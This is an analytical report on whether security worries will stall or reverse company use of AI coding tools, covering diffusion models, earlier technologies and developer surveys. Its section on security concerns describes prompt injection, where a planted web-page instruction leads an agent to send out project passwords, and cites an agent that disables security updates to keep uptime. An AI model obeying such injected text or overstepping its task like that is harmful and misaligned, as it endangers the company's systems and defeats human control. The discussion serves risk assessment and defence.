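# Company adoption of AI coding tools: will security concerns cause a plateau or a reversal?

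## AI coding tools in companies, and what would count as a plateau or a reversal

AI coding tools are programs that write, explain or change software code, either on request in ordinary language or by continuing what a person has begun to type. They run on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and code to predict what comes next. GitHub, the most common platform for storing and sharing code, released the first mass-market tool, Copilot, in 2021. Most professional developers now use these tools at work, but security managers report growing concern about them and some large companies have restricted them. It is hard to say whether those concerns are slowing, capping or reversing adoption without defining adoption, because a company can reduce its use in one respect while expanding it in another.

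### From completing a line to carrying out a task

Software that finishes a programmer's line is about thirty years old. *Generative AI in Software Development*, a June 2026 report from eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs large border and justice databases, starts its history with Microsoft's IntelliSense, which used the grammar of the programming language and could complete little more than function names. GitHub's Copilot could suggest a whole line or function, which the developer saw in grey and accepted by pressing Tab. GitHub put it on general sale in June 2022 for $10 a month, after a year's preview. According to Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Copilot 'AI Pair Programmer' Now Generally Available at $10/Month* (2022), GitHub made it an add-on to existing code editors so that it would not get in the developer's way. The original version read only the lines around the cursor. *The Design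 Space of LLM-Based AI Coding Assistants* (Lau and Guo, 2025), a comparison of 90 tools, attributes that limit to the models of the day, which could take in roughly 4,000 words.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and developers could now describe a problem in conversation, paste in an error message or ask what an unfamiliar function did. A chatbot in a browser worked only from what the developer gave it, and the developer had to copy the answer back into the project. Chat panels inside editors soon took in the files a developer had open, and later summaries of an entire codebase, but the developer still had to turn the answer into running software. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, distinguish tools by who executes the work: completion and chat tools, which this report calls coding assistants, propose text that the developer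 must read, adapt, put in place and run.

A coding agent operates the computer. Asked to find out why customers cannot reset their passwords, it can search the files, change several of them, run the tests, read the errors and try again. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loop. A surrounding program sends the task to the language model. If the reply requests a tool, such as a file search or a system command, the program runs it, after asking the user's permission if the settings require it. The program then adds the result to the record of the exchange and sends the record back to the model. The loop ends when the model's reply marks the task as complete.

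Those settings matter a good deal for security. For each tool, they can allow every use, require a person's approval each time, or forbid it. Two companies can therefore pay for the same agent and run very different risks if one lets it read files and propose changes while the other lets it install software and browse the web unattended.

Agents became practical quickly. According to Quispe and Xu, the best model of late 2023 resolved 1.96 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test that draws on real problem reports from GitHub. By May 2025 the best result was above 70 percent, though on a version of the test with human-checked tasks. Devin, from the startup Cognition, arrived in March 2024. The mass-market products followed between November 2024 and June 2025, first as agent modes in Copilot and the editors Cursor and Windsurf, then as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's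 Gemini CLI.

*Agentic Education* (2026) describes how the older products have added the new function. Copilot can now edit many files and use the command line on its own, and Cursor has changed in the same way. A company that approved Copilot in 2022 therefore approved a tool that suggested code inside an editor, but today's Copilot can do far more. By December 2026, *Autonomous AI coding agents demand a new security strategy* (Smith, 2026) was advising chief information security officers on how to manage agents' access and keep their use accountable.

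The users have changed too. According to Lau and Guo, they now include product managers, executives, and sales and marketing staff, who prompt for a working demonstration without ever reading the code. Browser-based builders such as Lovable and Replit generate a complete web application from a description. They are one of four types of tool in the review *Vibe Coding* (2026).

### Breadth, depth and range

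Breadth of use is the share of companies, or of developers, that use the tools at all. Its ceiling is the highest share of potential users that adoption can reach under given conditions. Once nearly every developer has a licence, breadth can hardly rise further. Depth of use is how much each user relies on the tools. Analysts measure it in hours, spending, share of code, or tokens. Tokens are the small units of text in which suppliers count AI use and often bill for it. eu-LISA puts the price of Claude Code at about €3 to €5 per million tokens read and €15 to €25 per million written, depending on the model. Range is the scope of use that policy allows, meaning which staff may use the tools, on which data, and with which permissions.

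These measures need not move together, and each misses something. Robbes and colleagues consider it essentially impossible to tell from a code repository, which stores a project's files and history, whether anyone used a completion tool. Agents do leave traces there, such as configuration files and co-author tags, so a company whose developers switch from completion to an agent can look like a new adopter when it is an old one. Token counts can rise without a matching rise in work, because an agent sends a growing record back to the model at every step and can therefore use far more tokens on a task than a chat about the same task would.

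A plateau is a lasting end to growth in a stated measure of adoption. It must be lasting because a few large companies hesitating at once could produce a single flat quarter. The measure must be stated so that a stall in licence sales alone isn't reported as a stall in adoption as a whole. A reversal is a lasting fall in a stated measure across companies, so one product losing customers or one company banning the tools doesn't count.

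Some smaller events can be mistaken for a plateau or a reversal. One is a pause, when a single company temporarily halts or delays use of the tools while it reviews the risk. Official use drops to zero, but actual use may continue. In guidance for its own senior leaders, the UK Government warns that prohibiting or delaying the tools can lead to unsanctioned use, where employees use AI tools their organisation has not approved.

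Narrowing means continued use by fewer people, on less data, or with fewer permissions. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise organisations to widen an agent's access and autonomy in stages and to roll them back after failures. A company that followed this advice would sometimes narrow its use while expanding it overall, so narrowing is not necessarily a retreat.

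Substitution is a move from one AI coding tool to another, which lowers one product's usage figures but not total adoption. Security concerns can cause it directly. *Vibe Coding* describes open-source tools that, with downloadable models, let an organisation keep its code entirely on its own machines. A company that switches to these tools no longer appears in its former supplier's usage figures, even though its developers still use AI to code.

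The measures can diverge widely, as a hypothetical company shows. It holds 500 licences for one coding tool, 440 for developers and 60 for sales staff, who use it to mock up demonstrations for clients. After a formal risk review of the tool, the company bars sales staff from using AI coding tools and changes supplier. It still buys 500 licences from the new supplier but leaves 60 unused. Meanwhile, its developers begin handing whole tasks to agents, and monthly token use doubles.

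| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the company use a coding tool? | Yes | Yes | None |
| Licences | 500 | 500 | None |
| People using the tool | 500 | 440 | Down 12% |
| Developers using the tool | 440 | 440 | None |
| Tokens per month | 2 billion | 4 billion | Up 100% |
| Tokens per user per month | 4 million | 9.1 million | Up 127% |
| Licences with the old supplier | 500 | 0 | Down 100% |
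| Groups with access | Developers, sales | Developers | Narrower |

The old supplier loses a customer, and the new one gains a large one. The number of companies that pay for coding tools does not change, but a survey of the whole staff would show a fall in use. Spending could rise or fall. If the new supplier charges half the old price per token, the bill stays the same even though token use has doubled. In the terms above, the company has narrowed its use and substituted one tool for another. It has not paused, and its changes are not evidence of a plateau or a reversal. But if thousands of companies permanently barred their sales staff from using coding tools, the share of all employees who use them could fall for good. That would be a reversal in that one measure, even as the share of developers who use them held steady and token use climbed.

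### Five security concerns

Official warnings about AI coding tools came before mass-market agents. In October 2024, France's cyber security agency, ANSSI (2024), and its German counterpart, the BSI, issued security recommendations for managers and developers. In the same announcement, ANSSI predicted that the tools would become indispensable. eu-LISA now sorts the risks by whether they arise in the code the tools produce, the data they receive, or the access an agent has.

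Flawed code is the most researched concern. *Insecure by design?*, by Glas, Nirschl and colleagues, reproduces a file-upload function from ChatGPT that works as requested but lets a visitor overwrite other files or upload a malicious program. Senior developers and software-security staff worry about this most because they have to find such faults in a growing volume of code. Glas and colleagues observe that in many organisations it is still unclear who is responsible for the review. The Record reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects companies to use AI to build more of their own software instead of renting it, and warns that some of this software will be vulnerable if those responsible tolerate too much risk.

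Lawyers and privacy staff worry more about data leaving the company. If a developer pastes a log file containing customer names into an outside chatbot while debugging, the company has passed personal data to a third party. Sharing source code can do legal as well as practical harm. The law protects trade secrets only if their owner takes suitable steps to keep them confidential, and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) argues that uncontrolled prompting can undermine a company's claim to have done so. Most large suppliers let business customers keep their data out of model training, but eu-LISA cautions that suppliers may still store logs containing prompts and snippets of code, and may later train on them.

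Prompt injection is hidden or hostile text that makes an AI tool act against its user's wishes when the tool reads it. For example, an agent looking up technical documentation might open a web page where an attacker has planted an instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside address. Language models are vulnerable because they take instructions in ordinary language, and much of the material they read is also in ordinary language. An attacker can do little with a tool that can only propose text, but an agent with a command line and a web connection can carry out the instruction. Dealing with this risk falls to the chief information security officer and the staff who monitor the company's network for intrusions.

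Agents can also exceed their instructions with no attacker involved. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that is told to maximize a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts. Operations engineers, who keep live systems running, and the managers who must explain the damage have the most immediate reason to fear this. The Directorate notes in the same guidance that when several agents share a task, scattered logs can make it hard to establish which component or design choice caused an error.

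The remaining concern is compromised suppliers or software packages. Developers build much of their software from packages that other people publish. Language models sometimes invent the name of a package that does not exist, and an attacker who registers that name can deliver malware to everyone who accepts the suggestion. Add-ons that connect an agent to other company systems carry a similar risk, because an attacker who compromises one may gain the agent's permissions. Purchasing and supplier-risk staff handle this concern inside the company. Its business customers also increasingly expect lists of software components and audit rights, according to Taylor Wessing.

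The people who have these concerns are often not the ones who benefit from the tools. Mössinger, writing for a consultancy, addresses AI enthusiasts, gatekeepers and decision-makers separately. A gatekeeper in the legal department does not benefit from the hours a developer saves. The concerns also call for different remedies. A company can respond to flawed code with more review, to leaks with limits on data or a self-hosted tool, to hijacked or overreaching agents with fewer permissions, and to a suspect supplier by switching to another. None of these remedies has to reduce the number of people using the tools.

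### The question in testable form

Deciding whether security concerns have caused a plateau or a reversal means asking whether adoption is now flat or falling, by a stated measure and across companies, and whether it would have been higher without those concerns. Answering the first question takes a reliable series of figures over time. The second is harder because nobody can observe the same companies without their concerns, so the evidence has to come from comparing similar companies with different restrictions, or one company before and after a restriction.

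Security concerns can lower adoption without causing a plateau or a reversal, and either can happen for other reasons. In the invented company, 60 salespeople lost the tool because of the risk review, so security lowered adoption there even though token use doubled. Breadth can stop growing because nearly every developer already has a licence, and spending can fall because prices fell. To attribute a plateau to security concerns, one has to show that growth in a particular measure has stopped for good and would have continued without them. For a reversal, one has to show that the measure has fallen across companies and would not have fallen without those concerns.

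## Adoption models and how earlier technologies fared under security worries

We can roughly estimate how widely companies would use AI coding tools if security were not a concern, either from a model of how new technologies usually spread or from the history of earlier technologies that worried security staff.

### Why people take up a new tool, and why they drop it

The sociologist Everett Rogers set out the standard account of how innovations spread in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962). He drew on about 500 studies, many of which looked at farmers deciding whether to plant new seed. He sorted people by how early they adopt into innovators, early adopters, early majority, late majority and laggards. Most people wait to hear how an innovation worked for others they know. Adoption therefore starts slowly, speeds up as there are more users to learn from, and slows again when few non-users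 remain. A graph of total adoption over time is S-shaped.

A good product can still fail to spread. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of adoption models, repeats Rogers's example of the Dvorak keyboard, which dates from 1932 and was more efficient than QWERTY but never caught on.

Rogers used the term discontinuance for giving up an innovation after adopting it, and he saw two main reasons for it. One is replacement, in which the user moves to something better, as engineers did when they replaced slide rules with pocket calculators. The other is disenchantment, in which the user is dissatisfied, perhaps because a government agency has declared the innovation unsafe. A company that switches from one AI coding tool to another is a case of replacement, and only disenchantment could lower the use of these tools as a whole.

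Adopters often abandon innovations. One study that Rogers cites found that in any given year about as many Wisconsin farmers gave up an innovation as took it up for the first time. Rogers also concluded that late adopters quit more often than early ones, partly because they have less money to make the innovation work. So if the companies now starting to use coding agents abandon them more often than early adopters did, security need not be the reason. He also found that American schools were less likely to drop a new teaching method if they had altered it to suit themselves. A company that cuts an agent's permissions to a level its security staff will accept is arguably doing the same thing, which could make it less likely to quit.

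### The Bass model, with people leaving

The marketing scholar Frank Bass turned this account into an equation in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) and tested it on sales of eleven household goods. He assumed that the more people have already bought a product, the likelier the remaining people are to buy it. With F as the share of eventual buyers who have bought so far, the equation is:

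dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The left side of the equation is the speed of adoption, and 1 − F on the right is the share who have yet to buy. The number p stands for outside influence, such as advertising, which works on people even when nobody around them has the product, and q stands for imitation, which gets stronger as F rises. Langrené and colleagues give the time of fastest adoption as (ln q − ln p)/(p + q). If p is 0.02 and q is 0.8, with time in years, that is four and a half years after launch.

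Bass was counting first purchases, so nobody in his model ever leaves. That works for refrigerators but not for subscriptions. Libai, Muller and Peres (2009), in *The Diffusion of Services*, liken a service to a leaking bucket, with customers flowing in and out at the same time, and add the outflow to Bass's equation. A simple version is:

dA/dt = (p + qA)(M − A) − wA

Here A is the share of potential users who now use the tools, M is the ceiling and w is the dropout rate. People who leave return to the pool of potential users and may adopt the tools again later. Libai and colleagues assume this partly because, if everyone who left stayed away for good, any constant dropout rate would eventually leave no users. The assumption also fits online banking, where some customers who gave up on the clumsy early services came back when the services improved.

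Security worry can enter this equation in several places. If companies hear from their peers about leaks and delays instead of successes, q falls. If banks or defence contractors rule the tools out altogether, M falls. If companies that already use them stop after an incident or a risk review, w rises. To find where adoption settles in each case, set dA/dt to zero, so that arrivals equal departures, and solve for A:

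qA² − (qM − p − w)A − pM = 0

With p = 0.02, q = 0.8, M = 1 and w = 0.05, this becomes 0.8A² − 0.73A − 0.02 = 0, and its positive solution is 0.94. The table compares that case with three others in which security worry changes one number. The values are illustrative, though q is close to the 0.836 that Libai and colleagues estimated for American online banking.

| Case | q | M | w | Years to reach 50% | Settles at | Potential users who quit each year |
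|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little worry | 0.8 | 1 | 0.05 | 4.8 | 94% | 5% |
| Slower imitation | 0.4 | 1 | 0.05 | 8.3 | 88% | 4% |
| Higher dropout | 0.8 | 1 | 0.20 | 6.1 | 76% | 15% |
| Lower ceiling | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 6.7 | 74% | 4% |

Slower imitation mostly delays adoption, which takes three and a half years longer to reach the halfway mark but still ends up fairly high. Higher dropout and a lower ceiling both leave about three-quarters of potential users with the tools, and a survey of current use alone could not reliably distinguish 76 percent from 74. With the lower ceiling, a fifth of potential users never start, and the rest seldom leave. With higher dropout, everyone is open to using the tools, but each year 15 in every 100 potential users quit and another 15 start or come back. Telling the two cases apart requires asking former users when and why they stopped.

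Either a lower ceiling (M) or a higher dropout rate (w) can cause a plateau or a reversal, depending on when the change comes. If w jumps to 0.20 after adoption has settled at 94 percent, adoption falls to 84 percent within a year and 80 percent within two. If M drops to 0.8 at that point instead, adoption also falls to 84 percent within a year. But if either change comes while only 30 percent use the tools, adoption keeps climbing and levels off in the mid-seventies. Early security worry can therefore reduce adoption as much as late worry, but it is much harder to notice because adoption never falls.

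In this model, a single scare doesn't cause a lasting reversal. Suppose an incident makes 20 of every 100 potential users quit at once, taking adoption from 94 to 74 percent, and w then returns to 0.05. Adoption recovers to 84 percent after one year and 89 percent after two. A fall lasts only if the dropout rate stays high, the ceiling stays low, or imitation stays weak.

The exact levels depend on details of the equation. Libai and colleagues assume that only customers who stay recommend a service, which would put the higher-dropout case at 70 percent instead of 76. One of the variants described by Langrené and colleagues divides q by the ceiling, which would raise the lower-ceiling case from 74 to 75 percent. In the model, each user also decides alone, but a company can give thousands of developers a tool, or take it away, in one decision. Real adoption figures should therefore move in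 larger jumps than the model's smooth curve.

Even the dropout rate is easy to misread, because a supplier's cancellations include customers who went to a rival. In data from Libai and colleagues, the Belgian phone operator Mobistar lost 23 percent of its customers a year. The researchers estimated that about 16 percent moved to competitors, so only about 7 percent gave up mobile phones. Cancellations of Copilot or Cursor would also overstate how many customers had given up on AI coding tools.

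### Why an unfinished curve hides its ceiling

Fitting a model to the adoption figures so far seldom gives a reliable estimate of the ceiling before growth has begun to slow. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why with the simplest S-curve, in which growth is proportional to y(1 − y/L), where y is the current level and L the ceiling. While y is much smaller than L, the term in brackets is almost exactly 1 whatever L is, so the early figures show how fast adoption is growing but almost nothing about where it will stop.

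The equation with dropout has the same problem. One market might have p = 0.02, q = 0.8 and a ceiling of 1, and another p = 0.025, q = 1 and a ceiling of 0.8, both with a dropout rate of 0.05. After two years, adoption is 8.7 percent in the first market and 8.5 percent in the second, and after three years it is 18.9 and 18.2 percent. Most surveys could not detect differences that small, yet adoption eventually settles at 94 percent in the first market and 75 percent in the second.

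More data of the same sort may not help. Sandberg and colleagues construct a family of curves identical until each reaches half its ceiling, so even perfect measurements up to that point could not distinguish them. They add that early figures come entirely from innovators and early adopters. If later groups behave differently, those figures carry no information about them. With coding tools, the early users were enthusiasts and technology firms, and the companies with the strictest security departments tend to adopt later.

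Estimates of the adoption ceiling also tend to be too low. Van Den Bulte and Lilien, in *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models*, found that the estimated ceiling is often close to the last observed figure and rises as new data come in. Across twelve innovations, each 10 percent rise in observed adoption went with a rise of about 5 percent in the estimated size of the market. In their simulations, where they knew the true ceiling, the estimate could be 20 percent too low. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, reports that fitting programs tend to flatten the curve as early and as low as their settings allow. It also reports the view that no estimate of the ceiling is reliable before the curve's midpoint.

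A curve fitted to the adoption of coding tools is therefore likely to predict an imminent plateau. Some analysts reported that company AI use levelled off in 2025, and a curve fitted to the data at that time would probably have shown a ceiling near that level. Forecasters of oil production have made this mistake for decades. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted a worldwide peak between 1985 and 2000. Sandberg and colleagues note that others have kept predicting an imminent peak since then, while production has continued to rise.

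When people are leaving a market, an adoption curve fitted without dropout estimates the level at which use settles, rather than the number of people who might ever use the product. When Libai and colleagues refitted the American figures with dropout included, their estimate of the potential market rose from 209 million to 255 million for mobile phones and from 75 million to 145 million for cable television. Across these two and online banking, the ordinary Bass model had underestimated the potential by an average of 30 percent. The same error could make a market for coding tools with many dissatisfied former users look like one that was always small.

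### Gartner's forecasts

The research and advisory firm Gartner has published three forecasts of how many software engineers at large organisations will use coding assistants. All three came out before adoption had visibly levelled off.

| Date of forecast | Share of engineers using the tools | Starting point given |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 50% by 2027 | Under 5% in 2023 |
| April 2024 | 75% by 2028 | Under 10% in early 2023 |
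| July 2025 | 90% by 2028 | Under 14% in early 2024 |

The forecast in Gartner (2023) was too low, since most professional developers were already using the tools before 2027 began. The 75 percent forecast in Gartner (2024) will probably prove too low as well. In the 2025 survey by DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, 90 percent of respondents said they used AI at work. The survey differs somewhat from Gartner's measure, because people chose whether to answer and "AI at work" covers more than coding assistants. The 90 percent forecast in Gartner (2025) is still open, and its target year has not begun. It has adoption climbing from 14 to 90 percent in four or five years, compared with about six in the worked example.

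Gartner raised its forecast for 2028 by 15 points in 15 months. Its press releases do not explain how it arrived at the numbers, so it is unclear whether it had overestimated the effect of security worries or misjudged something else. Still, there is little evidence so far that security worries will hold assistant use well below three-quarters of engineers. This evidence concerns only how widely assistants are used. The choice of measure also matters, because a company can count as an adopter long before most of its developers use an assistant. In its April 2024 release, Gartner reported that 63 percent of organisations surveyed in the third quarter of 2023 were piloting, rolling out or already using assistants, but it put use among engineers at the start of that year below 10 percent.

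Gartner's newest list of trends has no updated figure for assistant use, but it predicts that 70 percent of enterprises will run coding agents in sandboxes by 2030, up from 10 percent in 2026 (Gibson, 2026, *Top strategic technology trends in software engineering*). A sandbox is a sealed-off environment where an agent can run commands without reaching the company's live systems. Gartner also expects 60 percent of enterprises in regulated industries to move AI work onto their own infrastructure by 2028 because they worry about which governments can demand access to their data. In the model's terms, Gartner is forecasting limits on what agents may do and substitution between suppliers, neither of which requires a lower M or a higher w.

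### Four earlier technologies

Cloud computing, open-source software, Zoom and Adobe Flash all seriously alarmed security staff. The available figures measure different things for each, so the direction of change is more informative than the size.

| Technology | Security concern | Use around that time | Use later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | Most common limit named by EU companies using it, 2014 | 19% of EU companies, 2014 | 45%, 2023 |
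| Open-source software | Log4Shell flaw, December 2021 | In 97% of audited programs, 2021 | 96%, 2023 |
| Zoom | Bans by companies, schools and governments, spring 2020 | 81,900 customers with more than 10 employees, January 2020 | 467,100, January 2021 |
| Adobe Flash | Repeated attacks through unpatched flaws, especially in 2015 | 80% of desktop Chrome users met it daily, 2014 | 17%, July 2017; support ended December 2020 |

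**Cloud computing** means renting storage and computing power from a company such as Amazon instead of running one's own machines. In a 2008 survey by the research firm IDC, about three-quarters of IT managers rated security a serious drawback, more than for any other issue. The EU's statistics office, Eurostat, found in 2014 that 39 percent of companies using the cloud said the risk of a security breach limited their use. Companies that did not use it complained less about security and most often said they knew too little about the cloud. Cloud use more than doubled over the next nine years.

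Security worries persisted as cloud use grew. In a 2023 survey by the software company Flexera, 79 percent of respondents called security a challenge of the cloud, and cost had only just overtaken it as the top challenge. In 2019 a hacker took data on about 106 million people from Capital One's systems on Amazon's cloud, but the bank continued its move to the cloud and closed its last data centre the following year. Security concerns may still have led companies to move more slowly or keep their most sensitive data on their own systems for longer, and the Eurostat figures would not show either effect. The history fits a lower q much better than a lower M.

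**Open-source software** is code that anyone may read, copy and reuse. Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a free open-source component that many Java programs use to keep records of their activity. An attacker could take over a machine just by getting it to record a certain line of text. The head of the US cyber security agency called Log4Shell one of the most serious flaws of her career. Companies often didn't know whether their systems contained Log4j, and spent weeks searching for it.

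Companies did not give up open-source code after Log4Shell. The software firm Synopsys, which audits programs mostly for companies involved in takeovers, found open-source components in 97 percent of the programs it audited in 2021 and in 96 percent in each of the next two years. The open-source share of the code was also fairly steady, at 75 percent in 2020, 78 percent in 2021 and 77 percent in 2023. These figures were already flat before Log4Shell because nearly every program contained open-source code. Anyone who looked only at data from December 2021 onward could wrongly have blamed the flaw for the plateau. Companies did change how they managed the code, with more inventories of components and faster updates. Even so, a year later roughly a third of Log4j downloads from the main Java repository were still of vulnerable versions.

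Zoom was mainly used by businesses until the pandemic brought in schools, governments and families. Daily meeting participants rose from 10 million in December 2019 to 300 million in April 2020. Strangers broke into meetings, and researchers found that Zoom's encryption was weaker than the company had claimed. Within a few weeks, SpaceX, NASA, Google, Taiwan's government and New York City's schools barred or restricted it, much as several large companies barred chatbots in 2023. Zoom stopped work on new features for 90 days to repair its security. New York's schools lifted their ban in May 2020.

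Zoom's number of business customers more than tripled between January and April 2020, the same months as the scandal. The lesson for coding tools is limited because the pandemic had made video meetings almost compulsory. In the model's terms, p and q were too high for a handful of bans to show up in the total. Zoom's revenue more than quadrupled in the financial year that ended in January 2021 but rose by only about 3 percent in the year to January 2024. The reopening of offices and the spread of Microsoft's rival product, Teams, explain that slowdown better than the security scare years earlier.

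Of these technologies, only **Adobe Flash** disappeared. It was a browser add-on that played video, animation and games, and at its peak it was on nearly every desktop computer. Apple never allowed it on the iPhone. In a 2010 open letter, Steve Jobs listed poor security among his reasons, along with battery life and unreliability. In 2015 a leak from an Italian surveillance company revealed several unpatched flaws in Flash, and Mozilla blocked it in Firefox until Adobe fixed them. Facebook's security chief called on Adobe to set an end date for Flash. Adobe did so in July 2017, and Flash stopped working in early 2021.

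### Did reversal need a substitute and a withdrawal of support?

One hypothesis from the decline of Flash is that security worries cause a lasting fall in use only when users have a ready alternative and the underlying platforms withdraw support. The dates partly support this. HTML5, a newer web standard, let browsers play video without an add-on, and YouTube made it the default in January 2015. By the time Adobe announced the end of Flash, the share of Chrome users who encountered it on a given day had already fallen from 80 to 17 percent. Adobe's decision ended the remaining use. Apple and the browser makers had been restricting Flash for years by then, so the effect of HTML5 cannot be separated from the effect of those restrictions.

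Use of a technology can fall lastingly without a withdrawal of platform support, at least when the substitute is attractive enough. iWiW, a social network popular in Hungary before Facebook arrived, lost users although no browser or phone maker shut it out, and security played no particular part. *The role of geography in the complex diffusion of innovations* (2018) traces how its users joined and left. People joined along a curve like Bass's and left over a shorter period than they had joined. The paper divides the departures into three phases: before Facebook came to the country, while the two networks competed, and after Facebook had more daily visits.

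A ready substitute is not enough to reverse adoption either. Zoom's users could easily have moved to Teams or Google's video service, and some did, but Zoom kept growing because it fixed its security flaws quickly and demand for all video-calling products was rising.

The more serious difficulty is that Flash and iWiW lost their users to other products, while people kept watching video in their browsers and Hungarians kept using social networks. The history of Flash would be a good guide if Cursor or Copilot collapsed after a security scandal and its customers moved to a rival. None of the four histories is a precedent for a fall in the use of AI coding tools as a whole.

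Rogers mentions a closer case, in which the adoption of family-planning methods in several Asian countries levelled off and then declined because of rumours about the side effects of contraceptives. Fear of harm reduced the use of a whole category, although no better product replaced it and no supplier pulled out, so the hypothesis fails as a general rule. People can go back to what they did before. Companies could do the same, since their developers wrote code without AI until a few years ago, but going back would get harder the more a company had come to depend on agents. The firms best placed to withdraw platform support for agents are those that run code repositories and make editors, and several of them, including GitHub, sell agents themselves.

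This evidence comes from a few cases that people remember because of how they turned out. A technology that security departments stopped at the pilot stage would have left few usage figures and no well-known story, so these histories probably understate the effect of security concerns. The cases also differ in ways that could explain their outcomes apart from security. One involved a pandemic, and another involved a component buried so deep in other programs that no one could remove it quickly.

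Cloud servers, Log4j, Zoom and Flash could expose a company to an attacker or a careless employee, but coding agents add another risk because they choose which files to change and which commands to run. Companies grew comfortable with the cloud partly because they learned over years of use how it failed and how to guard against it. An agent can fail in ways its owner has not seen before. Suppliers also replace the model inside it every few months, so a year without trouble is less reassuring.

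## What surveys of developers and security managers report

In recent surveys, nearly all developers report using coding agents, and almost as large a share of security managers report concern about AI-generated code. Whether that concern means adoption is about to stall, as people sometimes claim, depends largely on who answered the surveys and exactly what the pollsters asked.

### Nearly every developer, for about half the code

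*AI Coding Agents*, by the code editor maker JetBrains, has the most detailed recent figures. It reports, from a survey of more than 15,000 developers, that 90 percent of professional developers used agents at work at least weekly between May and July 2026, and 68 percent used them daily. JetBrains set a quota for each region in proportion to its estimated number of developers. It then reweighted the answers by region, employment status, programming language and familiarity with JetBrains products, so that its own customers would not dominate.

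If developers who like AI were more likely to answer than otherwise similar colleagues, the figures are too high, and reweighting can't correct for that. JetBrains also sells AI tools, but this seems to have biased the results little, since only about 9 percent of respondents used its own AI tools and a competitor's tool ranked first.

An earlier JetBrains survey also has a headline figure of 90 percent, but it measures a broader kind of use, so the matching figures do not show a plateau. *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* surveyed over 10,000 developers in January 2026, most of them recruited through advertisements that did not mention AI. It found that 90 percent used some AI tool for coding, including chatbots such as ChatGPT, but only 74 percent had adopted specialised tools such as assistants, AI editors and agents. If respondents counted agents among the specialised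 tools, agent use rose by at least 16 points in about half a year, while the share using any AI had little room to grow.

Agent use, now at 90 percent, also has little room to grow, so a survey in 2027 will probably show almost no change whatever security managers decide. These figures count developers, whereas the measures from the payments company Ramp and the US Census Bureau count businesses and leave more room for growth.

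JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* reports the same respondents' estimates of how they had produced their code for work in the previous month. On average, they estimated that agents had written about 47 percent of it on their own, and that developers had written 38 percent with some AI help and 27 percent by hand. These figures add up to 112 percent because respondents chose ranges, such as 21 to 40 percent, and JetBrains averaged the midpoints. If they are scaled to total 100, the agents' share is 42 percent. Few developers measure this, so either number is a rough guess.

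JetBrains also grouped respondents by how they write code. About 31 percent were "agentic coders", who left 84 percent of their code to agents. Another 47 percent were "AI-assisted coders", who left 40 percent to agents, and the remaining 23 percent wrote mostly by hand and left about 10 percent to agents. Even with no new users, if the AI-assisted coders came to rely on agents as heavily as the agentic coders do, the average share of code left to agents would rise from 47 to 68 percent.

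JetBrains found that in China, Japan and South Korea, about a third of developers left more than 80 percent of their code to agents, compared with around 16 percent in Europe and the UK. Stricter data rules might explain some of that gap, but JetBrains did not report developers' reasons.

### Losses for Copilot and Cursor

Two well-known products lost ground in the same months.

| Share of developers using it at work | January 2026 | May–July 2026 |
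|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 29% | 21% |
| Cursor | 18% | 12% |
| Claude Code | 18% | 39% |
| Codex | 3% | 16% |
| Google Antigravity | 6% | 6% |

Copilot had also stood at 29 percent a year before the latest survey, so all of its decline happened in about six months. Cursor lost a third of its share over the same period, with the steepest drop in China. But the combined share of all five tools rose by 20 points, and overall agent use grew, so most of what Copilot and Cursor lost probably went to Claude Code and Codex. This is substitution, although JetBrains surveys a new sample each time and cannot track individual developers as they switch tools. Many developers also use several tools, so the 20-point rise does not mean that another 20 percent of developers started using them.

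Security may still have influenced which products gained. In January, 40 percent of developers at companies with more than 5,000 employees used Copilot, well above its share elsewhere. Large companies tend to have slow approval procedures and existing contracts with Microsoft, GitHub's owner. Either could have kept their developers on Copilot for longer, and JetBrains' figures cannot be used to separate the two effects.

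### Stack Overflow and the jump in trust

The longest annual series comes from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Its *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of respondents using AI tools rose from 44 percent in 2023 to 62 percent in 2024 and 79 percent in 2025. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains that Stack Overflow used to ask whether people used AI in their development process, but in 2026 it asked about their role at work and had them tick the kinds of tool they used. It also dropped the question that had identified professional developers. Part of any change after 2025 could therefore come from the new questionnaire.

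Anyone can take Stack Overflow's developer survey, which the company promotes mainly through its own site, blog and email list. Programmers who now take their questions to a chatbot are less likely to see it, so its figures for AI use could be too low.

Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports 30,903 responses. Among those who used coding assistants or agents, 73 percent used them daily. Among people developing with AI, 67 percent used it to generate code in areas they knew well, but only 20 percent used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. A year earlier, in Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 76 percent did not plan to use AI for deployment and monitoring. Security concerns could explain this pattern, but so could doubts about the tools' accuracy.

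Agent use also grew quickly among Stack Overflow's users. *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that daily use at work rose from 14 percent in 2025 to 37 percent in a smaller poll in April 2026, and that use at any frequency rose from 31 to 59 percent. That is far below JetBrains' 90 percent. The April poll included students and academic researchers. Stack Overflow's 2025 definition required an agent to work with little or no human intervention, so developers who approve each of an agent's steps might have answered no.

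In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 87 percent of respondents had some trust in AI output, up from 31 percent the year before. Stack Overflow had changed both the question and the possible answers, so the increase may not mean that lack of trust, one of the main obstacles to adoption, has almost disappeared.

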